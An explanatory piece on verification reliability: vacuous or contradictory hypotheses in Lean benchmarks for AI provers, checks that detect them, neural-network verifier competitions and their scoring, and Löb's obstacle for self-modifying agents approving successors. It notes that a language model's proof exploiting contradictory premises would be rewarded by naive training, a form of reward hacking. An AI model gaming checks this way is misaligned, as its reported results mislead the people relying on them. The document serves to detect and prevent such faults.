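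Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a conflict of this kind in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. The problem is about an infinite word made of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ and n is a positive integer. To express that N is minimal, the Lean version stated that no N′ smaller than N is a period of the word. But it let N′ be any natural number, and in Lean those start at 0. The hypotheses then refute themselves:

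1. Since n is at least 1 and N is greater than 2ⁿ, N is at least 3. So 0 is smaller than N.
2. By the minimality hypothesis, 0 is not a period of the word.
3. Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, and the theorem follows by explosion.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a language model's proof that succeeds only because its premises conflict, and it contains no combinatorics. The kernel correctly accepts it. Training that rewards every accepted proof would reward this one, and the model would get better at finding badly written hypotheses.

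The error is easy to repair because the proof shows which hypotheses it used. The faulty hypothesis should have said that no N′ with 0 < N′ < N is a period, and CombiBench has since corrected the statement.

For larger collections, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a checker that tries to refute a theorem's hypotheses automatically, using Lean's simplifier and a procedure for linear arithmetic. The checker can catch "x < 0 and x > 0", but it will miss conflicts that take deeper mathematical reasoning to find.

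Both this test and the satisfiability test can miss a theorem whose hypotheses hold only in a trivial case. One of the audit's examples is about numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ arranged in a circle, so that aₙ₊₁ is a₁ again. The Lean version required all n + 1 entries to be strictly increasing and the last to equal the first, which is impossible for a list with two or more entries. But the version in the paper allows n = 0, and a list with a single entry meets both conditions. The hypotheses are therefore consistent and False cannot be derived from them, although the theorem is vacuous for every circle of interest. Adding n ≥ 2 before running the test would expose the conflict. Testing the premises together with a description of the intended case is generally safer than accepting the first example the solver finds.

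### What the audit of Lean benchmarks counted

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on five benchmarks for AI provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The 13 released variants of these benchmarks contain 10,318 problems in total. Many are duplicates, since seven of the variants are versions of miniF2F and two of those contain the same formal statements. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 are mechanically certified.

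Neither figure is a count of vacuous theorems. Most of the 4,833 are warnings about Lean's arithmetic, where dividing by zero gives 0, as does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A theorem that relies on the ordinary rules may therefore mean something its author didn't intend, but often another hypothesis already excludes the problem. The researchers labelled 55 such warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 42 were real.

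The 398 certified findings include at least three kinds of fault:

- There are 199 unsound axioms, all of them in ProverBench. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a prover can cite it instead of proving anything.
- In 79 cases the checker found concrete values that satisfy the hypotheses and make the conclusion false.
- The rest include the vacuous theorems. The paper's table has no separate column for these, but if the categories don't overlap, there can be at most about 120.

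The type of fault in a theorem matters because a vacuous theorem is too easy to prove and a false one is impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how faults affect scores using 20 problems with certified faults. They corrected each statement by hand and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

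All 20 originals were unprovable, so this test shows that false statements can lower a prover's score, but it doesn't measure how much vacuous theorems raise one. The paper's closest evidence on that comes from ProofNet, where some formal statements were weaker than the textbook problems they came from. Provers scored lower on a version in which people had repaired these statements. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects on the score may partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score isn't evidence that the problems are sound.

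In the same study, two language models from 2025 compared the theorems for 92 problems with the original problem statements, looking for six types of error. Both did badly on "formalization errors", the category that includes contradictory premises. The better model's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.18 for this category and 0.57 for wrong definitions. Newer models may well do better, but a mechanical check doesn't depend on anyone noticing the contradiction.

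### Replacing the goal of a finished proof

An existing proof can be tested for reliance on conflicting premises without finding the contradiction again. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) replaces the theorem's conclusion with VacQ, an opaque statement about which Lean has no information, and leaves the proof unchanged. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on what the theorem claimed, most likely because it derives False from the hypotheses. The language model's proof of the CombiBench problem would fail this check because it works for any conclusion.

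Mei and Douglas are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work by the US standards institute NIST, into Lean. One entry is about the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z) in the first quadrant of the complex plane, where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The reference work lists these zeros in order of increasing absolute value and gives an approximate formula for those far down the list. The Lean version assumed that the list contains every zero in the quadrant and that their real parts strictly increase. These two hypotheses cannot both be true:

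1. If x + iy is a zero, so is its mirror image y + ix.
2. Zeros far down the list lie very close to the real axis, so their mirror images have real parts close to 0.
3. Some zero in the quadrant therefore has a smaller real part than the first zero on the list.
4. The list contains that zero because it contains all of them, but its real parts only increase from the first one on.

Only the vacuity check flagged this theorem. The proof compiled, and every other method in the comparison accepted the theorem, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. This is weaker evidence for the check than it sounds, because the check was developed in response to a review that found the conflict in this proof.

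Restoring the original order, by absolute value, is not enough to remove the conflict. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a complete list cannot be strictly increasing in that order either. A consistent version also has to drop one zero from each mirrored pair. In Mei and Douglas's procedure, an agent corrects simple faults and reruns the checks, while people deal with the difficult ones. Rerunning the checks is well worth doing here, because an obvious repair can leave a conflict behind.

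The opaque-goal check needs a finished proof, so Mei and Douglas could not use it on two of their datasets and looked there only for theorems with trivial proofs. It can also miss a vacuous proof that works on the goal before using the contradiction. For example, the Fresnel theorem has two conclusions, one about the real parts and one about the imaginary parts. If its proof had begun by splitting them, it would no longer have compiled with VacQ, which cannot be split, and the check would not have flagged the theorem.

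False alarms are common too. On 617 statements from six research projects, the vacuity checks raised 12 flags, and experts found real defects behind four of them. Some correct theorems have short proofs because they follow directly from a definition, and a program that searches for trivial proofs can flag them. A reviewer can clear a dozen flags quickly, so the false alarms seem acceptable.

### Which premise did the proof use?

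Programmers have a similar check called smoke testing. They insert "assert false" at various points in a program and run the verifier. If the verifier accepts the assertion, either the premises at that point conflict or the program can never reach it. In *ProofPulse*, Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026) object that smoke testing produces many warnings and doesn't find redundant specifications.

ProofPulse works with Dafny, a programming language in which callers must establish a method's preconditions and the method must guarantee its postconditions. It uses the solver's unsat cores to identify which lines each proof depended on. It then sorts the program's lines into those that helped prove a postcondition, those that supported only other checks, and those that no proof used.

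In one example, Dafny verifies a method whose postcondition is 2 == 3. ProofPulse marks the whole method body as unused and shows that the postcondition depends on a single precondition, which no input can satisfy. This tells the programmer which line to correct, whereas an accepted "assert false" would only have shown that something was wrong. Without ProofPulse, the method would have looked verified until someone wrote a caller, which would probably have exposed the mistake because it would have to prove the impossible precondition.

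Silva and colleagues tested ProofPulse on 252 programs written by language models, whose specifications other researchers had rated for quality by hand. Using minimized unsat cores, the tool classed the preconditions of 63 programs as necessary, and the human labels agreed every time. It missed six others. These results concern how strong or necessary a specification is, so they don't show how reliably the tool finds conflicts, and the method that proves 2 == 3 is only one example. ProofPulse may also report a line as unused when there is no conflict. The postcondition may be too weak to need the code, or the line may contain a "for all" statement, which ProofPulse always reports as unused because of how Dafny passes such statements to the solver.

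### Assumptions that hide a behaviour

The satisfiability test would also have missed a fault in a specification for a hardware queue. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, describes the Formal Context Protocol, a method for checking hardware, code and other work produced by language models. Two models separately translate each requirement into a formal property with its assumptions, and standard solvers do the rest. The protocol runs a different check for each way in which the premises or requirements can go wrong:

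- To test a trigger, a solver looks for a run in which it occurs. The result is either such a run or a proof that there is none.
- Assumptions are meant to restrict only the system's surroundings. The solver therefore looks for a state that the system can reach in which every possible input would break an assumption.
- To test the requirements against each other, the solver looks for inputs for which no output would satisfy all of them.

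The queue's specification included a rule for users, "the producer shall not push while full", which one of the models turned into an assumption. The assumption is consistent, and the check on the surroundings rightly accepted it, because a producer can always refrain from adding an item. But it also removed every run in which someone adds an item to a full queue, which is where one would expect a faulty queue to lose data. The trigger check proved that two of the model's properties had become vacuous.

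Comparing this model with the other translation also showed that each of its requirements had become weaker. An earlier version of the protocol had missed this because it pooled the assumptions of both translations before comparing their properties. The bad assumption therefore affected both sides, and the protocol wrongly certified four requirements. Shashank removed all four errors by changing the protocol to compare each property under its own assumptions only.

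Conflicting requirements, unlike conflicting premises, make an honest proof impossible. In one of Shashank's examples, an online shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and adding items to the cart must never lower the total. A $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, so adding a one-cent item lowers the total to $50.00. No program can follow both rules. Three language models identified the conflict and resolved it differently. Each wrote at least 134 tests, and its program passed them but still breaks one of the rules.

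The protocol's first search for conflicts found none because it didn't include a cart right at the threshold. A second search, which compared neighbouring boundary values, found the conflict between $49.99 and $50.00 before any code was written. Only the shop can repair this specification, by deciding which rule overrides the other. Until it does, no other team should use "the checkout follows all its rules" as a premise in a proof.

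On four hardware designs, Shashank compared the protocol with accepting any property that a language model had written and a solver had proved. The simpler method certified 56 of 244 violated requirements, or 23%, and the protocol certified none. But the protocol requires a lot of work from people. On correct designs, it accepted only 31 of 104 translated requirements without human review. Vacuity checks account for only part of the improvement, because many of the faulty properties had the wrong timing or conditions rather than being vacuous. The rates may also be different elsewhere, because the study's single author planted many of the defects himself and used only Claude models.

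The protocol did give false assurance on one programming task. A gift card had a limit of $500, and any load of $100 or more earned a $5 bonus. The instructions required the card to reject loads that would take it over the limit, but did not specify whether the bonus counted. Read literally, they required the card to accept a load of $495.01, whose bonus would then break the limit. Both models that translated the instructions, and all three that wrote the code, assumed that the card should count the bonus towards the limit when deciding whether to accept a load. This removed the conflict before the premises reached a solver. The premises were consistent and the proofs were valid, but the protocol certified three violations of the literal instructions. Shashank then had another model translate the ambiguous phrase using the other interpretation. The translations now disagreed, so the protocol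 referred the question to a person.

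## What happens when two verifiers give opposite answers?

The Formal Context Protocol refers a question to a person when two translations of it disagree. Neural network verifiers may also disagree, with one reporting "proven" and another "violated" for the same network and property, in which case at least one verdict is wrong.

### A bug, a file format or a rounding error

One of the tools may have a bug, but two tools can also contradict each other when both have searched correctly, because they read the specification differently or calculated the network's output differently.

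The two-neuron network from earlier outputs y, the absolute value of its input x. The claim is that y ≤ 1 whenever −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, so a verifier searches that range for an input with y > 1 and finds none. Suppose a second verifier's parser, the part that reads the specification file, turns "y > 1" into "y ≥ 1". This verifier finds x = 1 and reports a violation. Its search worked correctly, but x = 1 gives y = 1, which satisfies the original claim.

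Rounding can also make two verifiers disagree. In a larger network, a computer may calculate an output as 1.0000001 when exact arithmetic would give 1. A tool that relies on the computed value then finds a violation, while a tool that reasons about exact numbers proves there is none.

Tools in the annual verification competition could misread specifications. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and these differed slightly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with parsers for several programming languages, but tools could still fall back on the old version when they encountered something unfamiliar. Agate, an early-stage tool by David Shriver, used a custom parser that could not handle strict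 inequalities such as y > 1. Such a limitation does little harm if the tool stops with an error, but much more if it continues with y ≥ 1 instead.

### Who has to prove it?

A safety team can investigate a disagreement by hand, but the organisers of the 2026 competition needed a rule that a program could apply. The competition had thirteen tools and 3,618 problems, and nobody knew the right answer to most of them in advance.

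The organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, which must supply a counterexample. They run the network on that input themselves and ignore the output the tool claimed. If the network's output breaks the property, the violation is real, and any other tool is wrong if it reported a proof. If the counterexample is missing or invalid, the organisers penalise the tool that reported the violation.

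A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" scores nothing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give the same scores and burden of proof for the year before. At these rates, reporting a doubtful answer raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 93.75% (150/160) likely to be right. The penalty is a weaker deterrent in practice because a tool with a negative total on a problem set scores zero for that set. NeuralSAT totalled −3,270 points on the sentence classifiers despite 963 correct answers, and still came fourth overall.

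The verifier that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, because one run of the network can check it. A false proof therefore counts as correct until somebody refutes it. That is tolerable in a contest, but a company deciding whether to put a network in a car should not use the rule, because every undiscovered error would count in the network's favour.

A short list of penalties is poor evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox, which took part in both years, samples a network's outputs, searches for the highest and lowest values, and reports a proof if the extremes it finds don't violate the property. It may miss a more extreme value, and its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 it reported 204 proofs in the main track and received two penalties in total.

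### Counterexamples that miss by a hair

Until 2026, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it met the constraints within a fixed tolerance. The tolerance allowed for computer rounding, but it also slightly enlarged the range of inputs being checked. In the two-neuron network, a tolerance of 0.0001 would admit x = 1.00005, which gives y = 1.00005 and breaks the claim. Under the old rule, a tool that proved the claim for the original range and a tool that returned x = 1.00005 could both count as correct, even though their answers contradict each other.

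Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter procedure for 2026. The input must now lie exactly within the permitted range. The organisers then run the network on this input in one fixed software environment and compare the output with the original specification.

| Input | Output in the reference run | Classification | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| In range | Breaks the property exactly | Correct | 10 points, and refutes any reported proof |
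| In range | Breaks it only if one allows an error of 0.0001 | Correct with tolerance | 10 points, but refutes nothing |
| In range | Misses by more than 0.0001 | Incorrect | −150 points |
| Out of range | Any | Incorrect | −150 points |

The input x = 1.00005 would now fail. But x = 1 is in range and gives y = 1, which would count as correct with tolerance. A tool could therefore still earn 10 points for reporting a violation of a true claim, while another earned 10 points for proving it. However, a near miss no longer establishes that the property is false, so it cannot be used against a tool that reported a proof.

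The middle category exists because a genuine counterexample close to the boundary can give a slightly different output in the reference run, for example if the software adds the numbers in another order. Giving the tool the benefit of the doubt seems fair in a contest, but a safety team that gets such a result should treat the question as open. If the car would be just as safe with outputs up to 1.001, the team may be able to avoid the question by using the verifiers to prove y ≤ 1.001 instead, since the disputed input would then no longer matter.

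The fixed environment makes the classification repeatable, but it remains arbitrary for some borderline inputs, because a different version of the software could put them in another row of the table. The reference run also rounds, so it could show an exact violation where the ideal network has none. A sound tool that had correctly proven the property of the ideal network would then lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of borderline cases depends on the software, whatever settings are chosen.

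### What the penalties count

Eight tools received penalties in the main track.

| Tool | Penalties | Where they arose |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, 294 on sixteen other sets |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on networks with planted counterexamples |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 on three other sets |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Logic puzzles with known answers |
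| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted handwritten digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Networks that generate road images |
| CORA | 1 | Logic puzzles with known answers |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Networks with planted counterexamples |

Ladner and colleagues include both incorrect results and missing counterexamples in these numbers, so they don't measure false proofs alone. A tool also gets a penalty when it correctly reports a violation but doesn't supply a valid counterexample. False proofs are the more serious safety problem because they may put a dangerous network on the road, while a bad counterexample file mostly wastes an engineer's time.

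Most of Agate's penalties are of the second kind. Shriver explains that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares the counterexamples made them invalid. The figures for the sentence classifiers fit this account, since 662 of those properties are false and Agate received 661 penalties. But the bug probably doesn't explain every penalty. On a set of 69 problems about power grids, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 62, and Agate received 15 penalties. At most seven of those penalties could be for the remaining problems, so at least eight were for properties that α,β-CROWN had reported as proven, and either those proofs or Agate's verdicts are wrong.

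Five tools had no penalties, including Vibecheck, which came second overall. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck reported 1,947 proofs in the main track, and nobody produced a valid counterexample to any of them. That is a better record than most of its rivals had, but the SobolBox result limits how much trust it can justify.

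### Networks with known counterexamples

The competition's rule can fail when a property is false but no tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, the Marabou team reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. No other tool had refuted any of these properties, so the rule imposed no penalty, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of how Marabou used an external solver. ACT's 200 reported proofs on vision transformers in 2026 are also unrefuted. Nothing indicates that they are wrong, and ACT includes a check that runs sample inputs and compares the results with its computed bounds. Still, anyone relying on those proofs would need more than the absence of a refutation.

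One remedy is to test verifiers on properties that are known to be false. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained small networks to contain such counterexamples:

1. They generated random points with random labels, and for half of the points chose a second point near the edge of the permitted range ε.
2. They trained the network to give the second point a wrong label.
3. At the same time, they trained it to resist an attack that starts at random places in the range and repeatedly nudges the input towards a wrong label.
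4. They ran much stronger attacks on the finished network and discarded every planted counterexample that an attack could find.

Steps 2 and 3 conflict because the network has to be wrong at one point and right almost everywhere around it. Two adjustments made this possible. First, training stopped increasing the wrong label's lead in score once it reached 0.01, because a larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find. Second, training used up to 300 recent attacks on each point, because a network that learned to resist only the latest attack tended to become vulnerable to earlier ones again. Without the second adjustment, no counterexample stayed hidden in any of the four settings compared.

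The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It also has 260 ordinary problems, so a developer cannot do well by answering "violated" every time.

Three of the tested verifiers reported false proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29 of the planted counterexamples, 19 of them in vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but nobody has established the cause. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported up to ten false proofs, all on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its mean.

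α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used the auto_LiRPA library to compute their bounds. The library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps, and it returned wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Before its developers fixed the fault, anyone who checked an α,β-CROWN proof by running NeuralSAT could have got the same false answer from both. A second verifier is a useful check only if it doesn't share the code that failed, and shared code is common. For example, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, also builds on auto_LiRPA.

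A pass on SoundnessBench is weaker evidence of soundness than a failure is of unsoundness. To measure how sensitive the benchmark is, Zhou and colleagues deliberately put faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One fault made the tool discard a random share of the new cases at each step of branch and bound, as if it had already ruled them out. On the four networks in this test, they had to discard between 38% and 45% of the cases before either tool reported a false proof, so a verifier that ignored a third of its cases could have passed.

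The 2026 competition included a 60-problem version of the benchmark. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, proved 14 properties and received its one penalty on the remaining problem. In the original study, verifiers failed to find most of the planted counterexamples. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but better search makes this kind of test less informative, because a tool that finds the planted counterexample never reaches the stage where it might report a false proof.

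Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester took another approach. He starts with logic puzzles made of clauses, like the one about the camera and the lens heater, and knows whether each has a solution. He converts each puzzle into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so he doesn't need to hide anything. Only half of the hundred puzzles have a solution, so the set can expose false reports of a violation as well as false proofs. Four tools answered all of them correctly in 2026. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore scoring tools against known answers where they exist, so that a penalty would no longer depend on another tool finding a counterexample.

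### Which arithmetic does a proof cover?

Even if a verifier has no bugs and reads the specification correctly, rounding can undermine its proof in two places. The verifier's own calculations may produce a bound that is slightly too tight, which would make the proof wrong even for the ideal network with exact numbers. The car's computer may also calculate a different output from the ideal network, so the car can give the wrong answer even if the proof is correct for the ideal network.

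The standard solution to the first problem is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always lies between them. This takes extra care and time, and it is harder on graphics processors, which most of the leading tools use for speed. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in both 2025 and 2026, say that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic. In 2025 they made this claim without restriction (Kaulen and colleagues), and PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor. In 2026 they limited the claim to ordinary processors, but PyRAT ran on a machine that also had a graphics processor, so the guarantee may not cover all of that year's results.

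The second problem is about deployment, and a verifier cannot solve it alone because it doesn't know what hardware the network will run on. An engineer can estimate the size of the error, though. If a computer adds n numbers, in any order, the result differs from the exact sum by at most

(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values),

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the common 32-bit format. For a neuron that adds 1,000 terms with absolute values totalling 2, the limit is about 0.00012, slightly more than the competition's tolerance. The actual error is usually far smaller, because roundings in opposite directions cancel.

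The limit depends on the size of the numbers added, not the size of the result. In the earlier example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the absolute values total about 2⁵⁴, so even the more precise 64-bit format allows an error of about 4 in a sum whose true value is 1. Training would rarely produce such a network, but somebody could build one deliberately, as Szász and colleagues did, and a buyer who downloads a network from a stranger has to consider that.

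A proof can allow for rounding if it includes a margin. Let δ be the most that rounding can change any score between the ideal network and the one in the car. If the verifier proves that the score for "stop" always exceeds every other score by more than 2δ, the car's network also outputs "stop", because rounding can lower the winning score by at most δ and raise a rival by at most δ. The stop-sign argument then no longer needs statement 3, that the deployed network is the verified one. It needs only the weaker premise that the deployed network's scores differ from the verified network's by at most δ, which an engineer can check.

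The stronger property is harder to prove, and it may be false even where the original one is true. Because δ is a worst-case limit, it grows with each layer and may be too large to be useful for a deep network. The team must also recalculate δ if the manufacturer switches to a less precise number format.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, but one that reports a proof usually returns only its verdict. Proof-producing verifiers also return a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate program can check.

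The two-neuron network needs only a short one, with one part for x ≥ 0 and one for x ≤ 0.

In each case, the certificate lists the conflicting constraints and the number to multiply each one by before adding them. Here every multiplier is 1 or −1. In the first case, where y = x, adding the negated claim y − 1 > 0 to 1 − x ≥ 0 and x − y = 0 cancels all the variables and leaves 0 > 0. Farkas' lemma, a result in linear algebra, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, so a ReLU network that satisfies its specification always has a certificate of this form.

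The checker confirms that the cases cover every permitted input, that each constraint belongs to the problem, and that the sums match the certificate. This requires no search, and the checker can use exact fractions, which removes the verifier's own rounding errors. But a long search by the verifier produces a long certificate, because every case that branch and bound rules out needs its own list of multipliers.

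Ladner and colleagues name certificates for unsat results as a longer-term goal for the competition. NeuralSAT's developers and others have published work on generating and checking them, but for now each method is tied to particular tools. Zhou and colleagues object that a proof-producing verifier cannot test the soundness of the many verifiers that others have built independently. This is true, but if the competition required certificates, each tool's developers would have to make their tool produce them, as they already do with counterexamples.

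A disagreement is much easier to diagnose when one verifier produces a certificate and the other produces a counterexample. If only one of them passes its check, the tool that produced the other has a fault. If both pass, the likely causes are the file format and the arithmetic rather than the search methods. An engineer could then run the counterexample through the network with exact fractions. If the violation disappears, rounding caused it.

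A certificate proves a result only for the constraints that the checker starts from. With the fault in auto_LiRPA, a checker that took its description of the average-pooling layer from the same library would have accepted the false proofs, because each sum would have been correct for the wrong network. The checker needs to build the constraints from the original network file with separate code. Even then, it cannot detect a specification that differs from what the engineers meant. If somebody has swapped the limits on brightness, so that no image is permitted, the proof will be empty but its certificate will still be valid.

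The checker can have bugs too, but it is much smaller than a verifier and therefore easier to review. People can also prove it correct in a proof assistant such as Lean, though they then have to trust Lean's kernel.

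## Can a verifier consistently assume that its own proofs are right?

If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove that everything it proves is true, although such a proof would make it easier to trust. This limit applies to any consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check.

### A contradiction from self-trust

□A means "this system proves A". A system with enough arithmetic can express such statements because a proof is a finite string of symbols, and we can encode any such string as a number. Whether a given number encodes a proof of A is then a question about numbers.

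Provability logic studies this reading of □. It keeps K's rules, including necessitation (if the system proves A without open assumptions, it also proves □A), and adds Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A.

Self-trust is the principle □A → A, for every statement A. The case where A is ⊥ is enough to cause trouble:

1. □⊥ → ⊥, by self-trust.
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥), by necessitation from line 1.
3. □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, by Löb's axiom.
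4. □⊥, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊥, from lines 1 and 4.

Line 1 is only the claim that the system is consistent, which seems harmless to add. The modal logic D adds the same condition to K, so D cannot be a logic of provability.

The usual response is to drop the system's assumption that its own proofs are right. The system can still prove theorems and use them in later proofs, but it cannot prove that all its theorems are true.

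Another option is to keep line 1 and block the step to line 2. Let S be ordinary arithmetic, let □ mean "S proves", and let S⁺ be S plus the axiom that whatever S proves is true. S⁺ proves □⊥ → ⊥, but S does not, so line 2 is false and the derivation stops. The drawback is that S⁺ has this axiom only for the weaker system S, not for itself.

One can also weaken the arithmetic that a system uses to reason about its own proofs. The logician Dan Willard constructed systems that prove their own consistency, but they cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product, so they are too weak for most reasoning about software.

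### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

We can't reject Löb's axiom alone, because it follows from more basic facts about proofs. Löb's theorem (1955) is the corresponding result that if a system proves □P → P, it also proves P.

The proof needs necessitation and two further facts, which the system can itself prove:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B): if it proves an implication and its first part, it proves the second part.
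- □A → □□A: if it proves A, it proves that it does.

The proof also uses a sentence ψ for which the system proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → P), so ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". Gödel showed how to construct such self-referring sentences in arithmetic. Suppose the system proves □P → P.

1. ψ → (□ψ → P), from the definition of ψ.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)), by necessitation.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), by distributing □ over the implications in line 2.
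4. □ψ → □□ψ, the second fact above.
5. □ψ → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → P, from line 5 and □P → P.
7. ψ, from line 6 and the definition of ψ.
8. □ψ, by necessitation.
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

Apart from the facts about □, the proof uses only ordinary rules for "if … then", so neither moving to intuitionistic logic nor rejecting explosion alone avoids the result.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is the case of Löb's theorem where P is ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ means that the system is consistent. If the system proves this formula, then by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥, so a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that one.

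For other statements, Löb's theorem means that the system can prove "if I prove P, then P is true" only when it already proves P. The logician Raymond Smullyan called such reasoners modest. They trust the particular beliefs they have proved, but not their beliefs in general.

### An agent that has to approve its successor

This limit is a problem for a program that replaces itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In the simplest version, each agent builds a successor only after proving that doing so will achieve its goal. Löb's theorem obstructs that proof, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

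*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines a design with two parts. An intelligent but untrusted suggester proposes an action, together with a proof that its expected utility (average benefit) is at least that of a default action, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the default action if the proof fails.

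Suppose the car's update program can install a patch to the braking code once it has a proof that the patched code is no worse than the old code. This does not require self-trust, because the program has the proof and can use its conclusion directly.

But the update may be a new version of the update program itself, which will later approve patches that nobody has written yet. The current version can prove that its successor will install a patch only after finding a proof that the patch is no worse. To conclude that these patches will in fact be no worse, it must also assume that whatever the successor proves is true. If both versions use the same proof system, this assumption is self-trust. Adding it makes the system inconsistent and therefore able to justify any update, but without it this argument cannot justify even a successor that is an exact copy.

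The Löbian obstacle also keeps the agent from accepting a bad argument. In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses standard set theory cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button. Any way around the obstacle must therefore also avoid the paradox.

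*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a modest remedy. The first agent can forbid the second to act and use it only to find proofs. The equivalent for a program that modifies itself is to restrict which parts of its code it may rewrite. If the car's update program can never change the part that checks proofs, it doesn't have to approve a successor to that part, but it also can't correct a mistake there.

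### Proposed ways round the obstacle

The simplest proposal uses a series of systems. T₀ is standard set theory, and each later system Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. The seventh successor has only T₀ and can't justify another in this way. Starting with a higher system allows more successors, but each is still logically weaker than the one before it.

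Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two constructions in which the chain never ends and no agent's system falls below a set strength. *Vingean Reflection*, an overview of the open problems, reports that one construction, Marcello's Waterfall, suffers from the procrastination paradox, while the other, parametric polymorphism, does not.

Fallenstein and Soares consider another endless series of systems more promising. Each system accepts the next one's proofs only for claims that some computer-checkable condition holds at every step. This includes the claim that, for every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world up to time t. It excludes "Someone will eventually press the button", so the agent cannot use this limited trust to justify waiting. The restriction suits safety well because many safety requirements are claims that something never happens.

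Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar took a related approach in 2015 using the proof assistant HOL4. HOL4 is based on higher-order logic, in which statements can generalise about properties and functions as well as objects. They assumed that a certain very large infinite set exists, which let them construct a model of the logic inside the logic itself. Anything provable in the original logic is true in that model, so they could infer A from "A is provable". The extra assumption makes their system stronger than the logic whose proofs it justifies, so this is not self-trust either.

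Löb's theorem is about proof, so an agent might avoid the obstacle it creates by reasoning with probabilities instead. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners. But Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. Fallenstein and Soares also report that an earlier probabilistic system had the procrastination paradox in almost its original form. Demski and colleagues sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

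*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead uses □ for the beliefs of agents that hold no inconsistent beliefs and do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem cannot be derived for these agents' beliefs. This may be a reasonable model of people, but for a proof checker, the facts used to derive Löb's theorem describe what the system can prove, and a designer can avoid them only by building a different system.

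### Is proof the right setting?

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that agents which rely on proof must still assume how likely different environments are, so their proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Approving an update involves reasoning about both the car's surroundings and the updated code. The objection is right about the surroundings, because no proof can establish how often the car will meet a stop sign in heavy rain. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but expect it to be useful for reasoning about a successor's source code.

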